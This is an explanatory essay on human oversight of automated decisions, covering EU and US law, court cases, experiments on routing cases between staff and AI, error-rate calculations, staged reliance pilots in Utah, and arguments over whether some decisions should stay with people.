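Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together the two articles cover most of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. They do much less to address the overseer's incentives. For example, an employer could give a well-trained reviewer full authority but judge them mainly on how many cases they finish.

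Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require overseers to resist the bias successfully. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that because the Act focuses on providers, it does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can add a warning to the screen, but the deployer decides how much time staff have for each case.

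It is also hard to test whether an institution has met this duty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle requirements like those in Article 14. An inspector could ask staff whether they have heard of automation bias, but knowing about it may not protect them, since errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled even doctors with AI training. The planted-error test from the previous section would show more, but the Act doesn't specify how many errors staff have to catch. The same paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, South Africa and Uganda as countries where looser rules on human involvement are already in force.

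The Act is stricter when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But EU or national law can waive this two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone's arrest or removal.

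Institutions don't yet have to meet these requirements. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime.

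### What must the decision-maker know?

A judge in Wisconsin may use a risk score without knowing how the software calculated it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its method secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

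The court also required a written warning with the scores. It must state, among other things, that the maker does not disclose how the tool weighs the factors, that nobody had yet completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. Judges can learn from this warning that they should be cautious, but not how often the score is wrong or in which kinds of case.

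The requirement for independent reasons is just as hard to check. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody had recorded the judge's view before the scores were available. Courts could check whether the scores changed a sentence by asking the judge for a provisional one first, as the reliance experiments asked participants for a first judgment.

In October, the Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform body, published its proposals in *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026). These are recommendations, so they impose no duties on judges or police unless governments, legislatures or courts adopt them.

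Under a 1976 English ruling known as *Tameside*, a public authority has to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for its decision. In that case, the education secretary had ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep selective grammar schools, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select the pupils. The order was unlawful because the secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils satisfactorily without them.

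Huq argues that an authority relying substantially on an AI recommendation should also have to inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. As the fraud example in the first section showed, the chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the local base rate, so it is reasonable to consider that information essential.

But a court can intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, even if more inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard can stay as it is, because what counts as reasonable will become more demanding as officials rely more on AI. The rulings Huq cites on the duty to inquire don't concern AI, so the argument is a proposal for how courts should apply them to decisions that use it.

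Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, proposes in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that courts check whether the official considered how relevant the system's inputs were, how accurate it was in actual use, what important facts it left out, and how uncertain the link was between its inputs and its prediction. The proposal comes from a lecture and doesn't bind any court, but a department could use it now to decide what to ask a system's provider. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns that an authority that can't explain where its key data came from may struggle to defend its decision.

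In the EU, the person affected also has a right to an explanation of how an automated system actually used their data to reach its result. The CJEU ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy when she asked for more.

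The explanation must be short and clear enough for the person to use to challenge the decision, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula. The court suggested it could be enough to say how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Loomis could not get such a review, because the Wisconsin court accepted that the maker of COMPAS could keep its method secret.

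This right is limited to solely automated decisions, although SCHUFA brings many credit scores within that category. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role most high-risk systems played in a decision, even when a person made it, if the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. To meet such duties, an institution needs information from its provider that its own staff could also use. The Dutch regulator has since consulted on draft guidelines that, according to Hogan Lovells, describe the general explanations companies should publish and the specific ones they should give on request.

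### Can an institution escape the rules by pointing to a human?

The US Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

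The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this wording to leave several tools out of the category. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, describes towers on the southern border that detect objects, assess whether they are likely to be people, and alert border agents. Under the memorandum, tools like this are presumed to be high-impact, but DHS decided that the towers are not high-impact, because the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

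DHS has a reasonable argument. Agents also use motion sensors to decide where to look, and they decide what to do once they arrive. If every alert were a principal basis for whatever followed, the high-impact category would cover many ordinary devices. Froude also argues more generally that people can't set aside an AI's output once they have seen it. That may be true, but it shows only that the output influenced them. Influence could be enough under the previous policy's wider test, but it isn't under the current one.

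Froude's argument is stronger for the decision to send agents. If they go mainly because of an alert, the alert is a principal basis for sending them, whatever they decide afterwards. The dispute then depends on whether an encounter with armed agents is a significant effect, as Froude maintains, or whether only an arrest would count. The presence of a human doesn't settle the matter, because a decision can have more than one principal basis and the memorandum allows agencies to classify a tool as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. DHS could support its position by publishing how often agents respond to an alert and how often they act without one.

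The AI Act has a similar exception. A provider can treat a system in one of the listed fields as not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception doesn't cover a tool that scores benefit claimants or job applicants, even if a person makes every decision.

Long before AI, English courts rejected decisions that officials had made in name only. Sales cites a case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. Officials may take advice but may not let the adviser dictate the decision. They also have to consider the individual case, so they can't follow a score inflexibly when the law gives them discretion. Sales suggests that using AI could be lawful if officials can show that they oversee it meaningfully, have the authority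 and competence to change the result, and consider all the relevant data.

A law can also specify who has to decide. California's SB 1120, which has applied to health insurers since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may do so, and they must first consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances. A doctor who refused a claim on these grounds in about a second, without opening the file, could hardly meet this requirement. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its system is not an algorithm.

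### Procedure and results

Nearly all of these rules prescribe a procedure. The ICO's draft requires a trained reviewer with authority and the relevant data, *Loomis* requires warnings and reasons, and *Tameside* requires reasonable inquiries. California specifies who decides and what they must consider. An institution could follow any of these rules while its reviewers made decisions worse, as Office B's did in the previous section's example. Their involvement would still have counted as meaningful under the ICO's criteria if they had read every file and had full authority to change the results.

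Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a result, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", with the aim of preventing or reducing harm. But the article mainly regulates how providers design the system, and it sets no limit on the errors that remain after review. The Dutch guidance recommends that institutions monitor override rates, but all three offices in the example had the same rate. None of the rules described here expressly requires deployers to measure how many decisions were wrong before and after human review, which a rule about results would have to do.

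## Which cases should go to staff, to the AI, or to both?

To decide which cases staff should review, an institution needs the figures that the law rarely asks for, the error rates before and after review. Suppose the AI alone is wrong with probability *e*₀, and the AI with a human review is wrong with probability *e*₁. If an error costs *C* and a review costs *R*, the review pays when

(*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *C* > *R*.

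Take a review that costs €20 and an error that costs €500.

| | AI confident | AI unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without review | 2% | 20% |
| Error rate with review | 1.5% | 10% |
| Value of a review | €2.50 | €50 |
| Review pays once an error costs more than | €4,000 | €200 |

If the AI is confident in 900 of 1,000 cases, reviewing all 1,000 costs €20,000 and prevents errors that would cost €7,250. Reviewing only the 100 unsure cases costs €2,000 and prevents errors that would cost €5,000. In the confident group, even a perfect reviewer would save only €10 per case, less than the €20 each review costs.

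When deciding which cases to review, an institution has to count the harm an error does to the person affected as well as its own losses. An insurer that counted only its own losses would rarely find it worthwhile to review refusals. If wrongful refusals and wrongful payments do different amounts of harm, the institution has to calculate the two separately. Review can also increase errors, in which case it is a bad idea even if it is free.

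*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that even when a reviewer knows things the AI doesn't, a review has value only if its findings could change the decision. The caseworker in the earlier example should refuse a claim only if the chance of fraud is above 20%, because paying a fraudulent claim does four times as much harm as refusing an honest one. If the AI estimates a 5% chance of fraud and nothing in the file could raise that above 15%, the office should pay the claim without a review.

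Now suppose the AI puts a claim at 16%, and reading the file would raise the figure to 40% one time in five and otherwise lower it to 10%. If the harm of refusing an honest claim is 1, then at 40% paying does an expected harm of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and refusing does 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The review therefore reduces expected harm by 1.0 in a fifth of such cases, or by 0.2 on average.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays. The readings improved on an image classifier's predictions. But when the researchers counted a false alarm as five times as bad as a missed disease, the readings almost never changed the best decision, even where the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most. Those weights are deliberately extreme, but the result shows why disagreement alone is a poor reason to send a case for review.

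### Ways to divide the cases

The simplest method is confidence routing, in which the AI decides cases where its confidence is high and staff decide the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested it on fact-checking. GPT-4o estimated the probability that a statement was true, and 1,501 online participants saw the estimate and could search the web before answering. The participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI (73.3%).

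Whether people or the AI were more accurate depended on how confident the AI was. When it put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. The most accurate policy was to automate those cases and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases improved accuracy by almost nothing, which is consistent with the radiology finding that each case should usually go to either the doctor or the AI. Seeing the estimate did help when people had to decide every case.

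Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best division gave people far fewer cases than before and was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The participants were also laypeople checking statements based on Wikipedia, and a caseworker who can telephone a claimant may contribute more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise concludes that the best arrangement depends on both the AI's ability and how much its information overlaps with the person's.

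Confidence routing ignores how well staff would do on the cases they receive. Learning to defer accounts for this by training the software on staff decisions as well. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces the method to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that the most accurate rule is to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. One method may therefore send a claim to staff when the other would leave it to the AI.

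| Kind of claim | AI right | Staff right | Confidence routing (85% cut-off) | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% | 93% | AI | AI |
| Foreign documents | 70% | 60% | Staff | AI |
| Recent hospital stay | 90% | 96% | AI | Staff |

In this invented example, confidence routing misroutes two of the three kinds of case. Learning to defer needs a good record of what staff decided without the AI, and the record goes out of date as staff leave, tire or gain experience.

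Software can also decide when to give advice while a person makes every decision. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online participants, who first predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release. In one group, the software then showed its own prediction only when it estimated that this would improve on the participant's. It did so 37% of the time.

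| Advice | Score (1 is perfect) | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | – |
| In every case | 0.770 | 31% |
| In cases chosen at random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When likely to help | 0.781 | 74% |

People accepted advice far more often when they saw it less often, even when the software chose the cases at random. The better score came from showing advice in the right cases, though the algorithm alone still scored slightly higher, at about 0.80. With selective rather than constant advice, false positives fell from 38% to 23% but false negatives rose from 42% to 51%, so a court that worried most about missed risks might prefer constant advice.

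*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks an expert for input on selected cases and gives it to a second model, which makes the prediction. This could suit a caseworker who knows one important fact but is less accurate than the AI overall. In the fact-checking experiment, however, combining people's answers with the AI's by formula would have been barely better than the best division of cases between them.

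With AI as a second reader, a caseworker decides first, the AI checks the decision, and a colleague settles any disagreement. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the caseworkers and the AI disagreed on 250, so the colleague would read only those files. This is more accurate than using the AI alone only if the colleague decides more than 150 of them correctly. The 50 claims that both got wrong would go unnoticed. A second reader saves no time on first decisions, so it suits work that staff have to do anyway.

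An institution can also reserve override rights for staff whose overrides help, like the 10% of mid-Atlantic bail judges who improved on the risk score. Other staff would refer doubtful cases to them. These people are hard to identify because a good record may be luck. A caseworker who was right in 12 of 20 overrides could have a true success rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. The office needs many overrides per person, on cases it assigned at random. Someone with authority to change the result must still be available wherever the law requires meaningful review.

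### Where the division goes wrong

Confidence routing, which sends the AI's low-confidence cases to staff, fails if the AI's confidence doesn't track its accuracy. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable setups. The setups agreed with human coders between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, but a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers in one setup and 41.0% in another.

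In the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers for review, and accuracy was 83.6% among the rest, compared with 69.6% for the full set. When the model reasoned before it answered, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the remaining answers were hardly more accurate than the full set. This may be partly because the software could read the confidence score before the model reached its answer. An office can catch this problem by grouping past cases by stated confidence and checking what percentage were right in each group. About 98% of the answers given with 98% confidence should be correct.

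An AI system can mislead staff by handing them a case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For some clinicians, the software hid the predictions likely to be wrong and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover those predictions.

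| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had all confirmed that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also differed in other ways. A hospital can't assume that staff will handle a case with a withheld prediction as they would if the AI had never assessed it.

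A low average error rate can hide a high one for a small group. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1.5% of confident cases for 95% of claimants and in 11.5% for the other 5%, perhaps because their records are incomplete. The average is still 2%. If a review halves the smaller group's error rate, it is worth almost €29 per case and costs €20, so reviewing that group is worthwhile even though reviewing all confident cases is not. The office should select those claims for review by the cause of the errors, such as missing records, because selecting them by nationality could itself discriminate.

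Staff get a harder caseload when the AI takes the easy cases. Suppose an office receives 900 easy claims a day that take five minutes each and 100 hard ones that take 30. Staff average 7.5 minutes a claim, or eight claims an hour. If the AI takes over the easy claims, it removes 90% of the cases but only 60% of the work. A manager who kept a target of eight an hour would give staff a quarter of the time they need. Their error rate on hard claims may also rise when they handle only those, so the office should measure it again after the change.

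A second AI used in place of a human reviewer may make the same mistakes as the first. Yorke's eight setups of one model all agreed on 908 questions, but their answer differed from the human coders' on 191 of these (21%). The coders were not necessarily right, because some of those questions cover more than one topic. Still, since the setups share a model, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to eight independent ones. A model from another company may be more independent, which an office can check by counting how often both models are wrong on the same cases.

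### How to find the error rates

A provider can't supply these error rates, because they depend on the institution's own cases and staff. The safest way to begin is silent running, in which the software scores live cases while staff decide without seeing the output. The institution can then measure how often the AI would have been wrong and whether its errors overlap with those of staff. Silent running doesn't show how staff will behave once they see the advice, and it doesn't solve the selective labels problem, which arises when decisions determine which outcomes become known.

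To learn how AI advice affects decisions, an institution has to show it to staff in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with its risk score. It can test staff review in the same way, by having staff check a random half of the AI's decisions. Small effects take many more cases to detect than large ones. With a standard test, an office needs about 200 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, it needs about 10,800 in each half.

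The office in the opening example doesn't have to measure the smaller effect. If a review costs €20 and an error costs €500, review pays only if it cuts the error rate by more than four percentage points, so it can't pay where the AI is wrong in less than 4% of cases. Ten errors in a random sample of 500 cases would put the AI's error rate between about 1% and 3.7%, too low for review to pay.

Many decisions have no later outcome to check against. For these, two members of staff can decide the same sampled case separately, without seeing the AI's output or each other's answer, and a senior panel can settle disagreements. This also shows how often staff disagree among themselves. An AI that differs from staff in 8% of cases is not obviously worse than a colleague if two colleagues also differ in 8%. The panel should look at some agreements too, since both people can make the same mistake.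 (Planted errors serve a different purpose, which is to test whether reviewers are paying attention.)

The checks have to continue after the AI takes over, and the sample has to include confident cases, because nobody else will look at them. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A monthly sample of 100 cases has an 87% chance of including at least one error if the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, but only a 39% chance if it is wrong in 0.5%. An office that automates high-stakes decisions needs larger samples because errors are rarer.

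The institution should also repeat the tests when the model, the rules or the mix of cases changes. Answers can vary even when the setup stays the same. When Yorke ran one setup five times on the same day, 5.4% of the questions received a different answer at least once.

### Letting reliance grow in stages

Utah is testing a way to rely more on AI as evidence accumulates. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults in a pilot that runs until 5 October 2027. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin and may not treat severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the pilot's stages somewhat differently.

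| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State of Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| Later review | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, with daily reviews afterwards | Weekly reviews afterwards |
| Samples | Weekly reviews of a sample | Monthly reviews of at least 10%, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

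According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a system can leave the first stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a case it should have stopped. If a patient is severely harmed, physicians go back to reviewing every prescription, so reliance on the system can shrink as well as grow.

Sample size limits what the early stages can establish. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate from 89% to 98%. If none of *n* patients suffers a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.5% after 600. Such error rates may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for drugs that can kill.

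A high agreement rate also doesn't show that a system is accurate. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If they saw the recommendation before forming their own view, the figure partly measures how readily they went along with it. A State of Utah presentation uses a better benchmark for an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

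The state has also tightened the Doctronic pilot. The AI could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, common drugs could have filled the quota while physicians saw hardly any prescriptions for less common ones. After the change, physicians will check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

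In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The stages are meant to make review episodic, which is reasonable if the error rate is low enough.

The board's medical objection is harder to answer. The board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A reviewer who checks each renewal against the rules could approve every one without noticing this. To detect such harm, the state would have to follow patients over time and compare them with similar patients who saw a doctor. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it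 had no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

### What dependence costs over time

The review rule treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for risks that grow as an institution comes to depend on a system, such as losing the ability to work without it. The office with 1,000 claims a day needs about 18 people to handle them all by hand, but only about seven once the AI handles the easy ones. If the software then fails for a week, 4,500 easy claims pile up. Clearing them would take the remaining staff nearly eight working days, even if they did nothing else and had lost none of their skill. The colonoscopy study gives some reason to think their skill would decline. The office can keep staff in practice by giving them a random share of easy claims, which can also serve as the blind sample.

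Relying on AI also worsens the data for the next model. If caseworkers usually accept the AI's recommendations, their decisions partly copy its output, and a new model trained on those decisions will learn the old model's mistakes as if people had confirmed them. Institutions should record whether a person or the AI made each decision, and whether the person had seen the AI's advice. Decisions that staff made without seeing the advice are the most useful for training and testing the next model.

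Some of the harm falls on people outside the institution. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they all use the same model and follow it, all three refuse the same 100 in 1,000. Each lender's error rate is still 10%, so none would discover the problem by checking its own decisions. A regulator could discover it by comparing refusals across lenders.

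An institution that can't work without a system has little bargaining power over its provider. The provider may raise the price, withdraw the model or replace it with a version that makes different mistakes. Yorke's study called GPT-4o by a general name that didn't fix the version, so some differences between runs five months apart may come from changes to the model. It also lost its original raw outputs when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them. An institution can reduce these risks by keeping its own copies of inputs, scores and decisions, and by negotiating a fixed version, notice of changes and time to test a replacement. It should do this before it cuts staff, while it can still realistically refuse the provider's terms.

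## Should some decisions stay with people even if AI is more accurate?

Suppose an office runs the tests described in the previous section and finds that its AI gets 5% of benefit claims wrong, its caseworkers get 8% wrong, and human review of the AI's decisions doesn't help. Out of 10,000 claims, the office would make 800 mistakes if caseworkers decided them all and 500 if the AI did. Defenders of a right to a human decision therefore have to show that it gives claimants something that justifies the 300 extra mistakes.

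Comparing the accuracy of AI and people makes sense only where a decision can be accurate. No measurement will show, for example, that a thief deserves four years in prison rather than five. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a human decide, but he would still keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgment and those where nobody can measure what the machine is meant to predict. Huq was writing about prediction software. Language models can now argue fluently for a particular prison sentence, but that doesn't settle whose values should determine it.

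### Judging people by the record of others

One objection to risk scores is that the state should act against people only for what they themselves have done. Officials who rely on a score judge a person by how similar people behaved, which on this view wrongs that person even when the score is correct.

The usual reply is that human judgment generalises too. A judge who jails a defendant for living out of state is relying on what other out-of-state defendants did, or on a guess about what they did. Huq adds that governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations, and that software can also consider detailed facts about an individual.

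Huq finds a narrower version of the objection more convincing and explains it with an example adapted from philosophy. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because they can see it. If the screen had been red, only the friend would have noticed. Punishing people for fraud because they resemble fraudsters is like relying on the owner's belief. An honest claimant with the wrong profile gets the same penalty as a cheat, so the penalty gives nobody a reason to be honest.

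Huq regards deterrence as the state's concern rather than the individual's, but honest claimants surely also have an interest in being able to avoid penalties by staying honest. An office can therefore use a fraud score to choose whom to investigate, but not as proof of fraud. This rule concerns evidence, so it applies whether software or a person makes the decision. Software that checks a claim against payslips follows it, while an official who signs a Robodebt notice based on averaged income does not.

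The rule doesn't help with bail, where the judge has to make a prediction. Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reports a speech of 28 November 2026 in which DY Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, set five tests for AI in court. He said judges must keep control of judicial decisions, and courts must not use AI probability scores at all in matters of personal liberty, such as bail. Courts must also tell litigants when they use AI, make sure the technology reaches people without digital access, and protect sensitive data.

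Chandrachud's second test would apparently rule out even a score that only advises the judge. But a judge who refuses bail because the defendant might flee is also estimating a probability, without stating it or checking how often such estimates are right. Judges would still make that prediction if the score were banned. To remove prediction from bail decisions, a country would have to change the grounds on which judges can refuse bail.

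### Reasons that people can contest

Someone who loses a benefit needs to know why and to have a way to respond. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) lists AI's inability to take part in "democratic reason-giving" among critics' worries. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

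However, people don't always give the real reasons for their decisions. For example, the pilots who shut down an engine in the flight simulator later insisted that they would not have done so. Officials may also make up their written reasons after they have decided. They give no reasons for many other decisions, such as when a police officer stops someone in the street.

A person can sign a decision without having supplied the reasons for it. Nevada planned to have AI analyse the evidence in unemployment claims and draft rulings, including the reasons given to claimants, which a human referee would sign if they agreed. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes.

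Institutions can also make automated decisions easier to challenge. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest such decisions, modelled on the American right to due process. A system could show people which facts it used and let them correct any errors. If Taylor had seen the record behind the flag, she might have been able to correct it without an official deciding her whole application from scratch.

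Huq objects even to a general right to have a person review the machine's decision, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the AI refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and 100 people appeal, 20 with a good case and 80 without. A reviewer who allows 80% of the good appeals and 10% of the bad ones corrects 16 mistakes and makes eight new ones. If the reviewer instead allows 25% of the bad ones, they make 20 new mistakes, more than they correct. The other 30 wrongly refused people never appeal, and Huq expects wealth and social class to influence who appeals.

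This count treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If wrongly refusing a claim does three times as much harm as wrongly paying one, even the less careful reviewer does 48 units of good and only 20 of harm. Huq would rather spend the money on improving the software, which could help everyone it would otherwise misjudge in the future. But later improvements don't help the person wrongly refused today, and successful appeals can show an office what to fix.

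### Who takes the blame

Software can't be punished or feel remorse, so it seems natural to want a person to answer for each decision, but that person may be blamed for something they hardly controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

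One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

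In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and the backup driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down, but investigators reported that the software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. The operators also did make mistakes. Sometimes the technology gets the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity, but in this case investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it. The technicians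 also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, so the case suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed when they seem to have had a chance to prevent the harm. A caseworker's signature gives that impression, even if the caseworker had less than a minute to read the file.

The need for accountability is therefore a reason to name an official who approves the system, sets its threshold and can switch it off, but a poor reason to have a person review every case. Naming an official fits the tracing condition described earlier, under which someone must understand both the system and their responsibility for it. Australia's anti-corruption body found serious misconduct by two people over Robodebt, even though often no official had checked the individual debts. But it reached those findings years after the harm.

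### Who holds public power

Officials use power on the public's behalf, and voters, parliaments and courts can hold them to account. Critics argue that software should not exercise that power because no one can hold it to account. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues in reply that software could make government more accountable, because designers have to state the software's goal with mathematical precision. American courts, by contrast, have let Congress give agencies goals as vague as the "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

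A system's goal may be precise but set by someone without the authority to set it. Poland's Constitutional Court objected to job-centre profiling because the government, not parliament, had decided which data to use. A parliament can choose the data, the goal and the threshold without requiring a person to decide each case, so this objection is also mainly about who controls the system.

Officials can refuse to apply a rule that turns out to be cruel, but an approved system can't. Huq accepts that human discretion can help the law adapt and limit the power of the people who write it, but argues that a country can put such checks elsewhere in its institutions, so they don't justify an individual right to a human decision. This is persuasive where the other checks work, but the Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits for years. Caseworkers didn't stop it either, so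 keeping people involved is at best a weak safeguard against bad policy.

### Comparing AI with real institutions

Defenders of automation object that critics compare AI with an ideal official. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that the proper comparison is with the people and procedures that governments actually have, which are subject to fatigue, prejudice and pressure to agree with colleagues. US officials who decide disability benefits, for example, reach markedly different results from one another.

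Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call unwanted variation of this kind noise. Two judges in the same courthouse may give different sentences for the same crime, or one judge may decide differently in the morning and the afternoon. Bias, by contrast, pushes decisions in a consistent direction. Where a right answer exists, the two combine as

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

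with noise measured as a standard deviation.

Suppose the right price for an insurance policy is £1,000. Staff quote £1,000 on average, but with a standard deviation of £200, so their average squared error is 40,000. Software that always quotes £1,100 has a squared error of 10,000. The staff's mistakes don't cancel out, because the insurer loses customers when it quotes too high and loses money on claims when it quotes too low, as Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* points out. But the software overcharges every customer, and a consistent error like this could fall on one group of people.

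Inconsistency between judges weakens the argument that people should make these decisions because they treat each defendant as an individual. A defendant whose sentence depends on which judge is free that day isn't being judged on their own merits. Huq notes that after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between defendants, but Huq doubts it.

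An institution can reduce noise without AI. USApp's *Book Review* describes noise audits, in which several people judge the same cases, and suggests assigning cases to panels of judges. Averaging four independent judgments halves the noise. Some variation is useful, because an applicant wrongly refused by one lender can try another. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects that Kahneman and colleagues gloss over the problems of AI.

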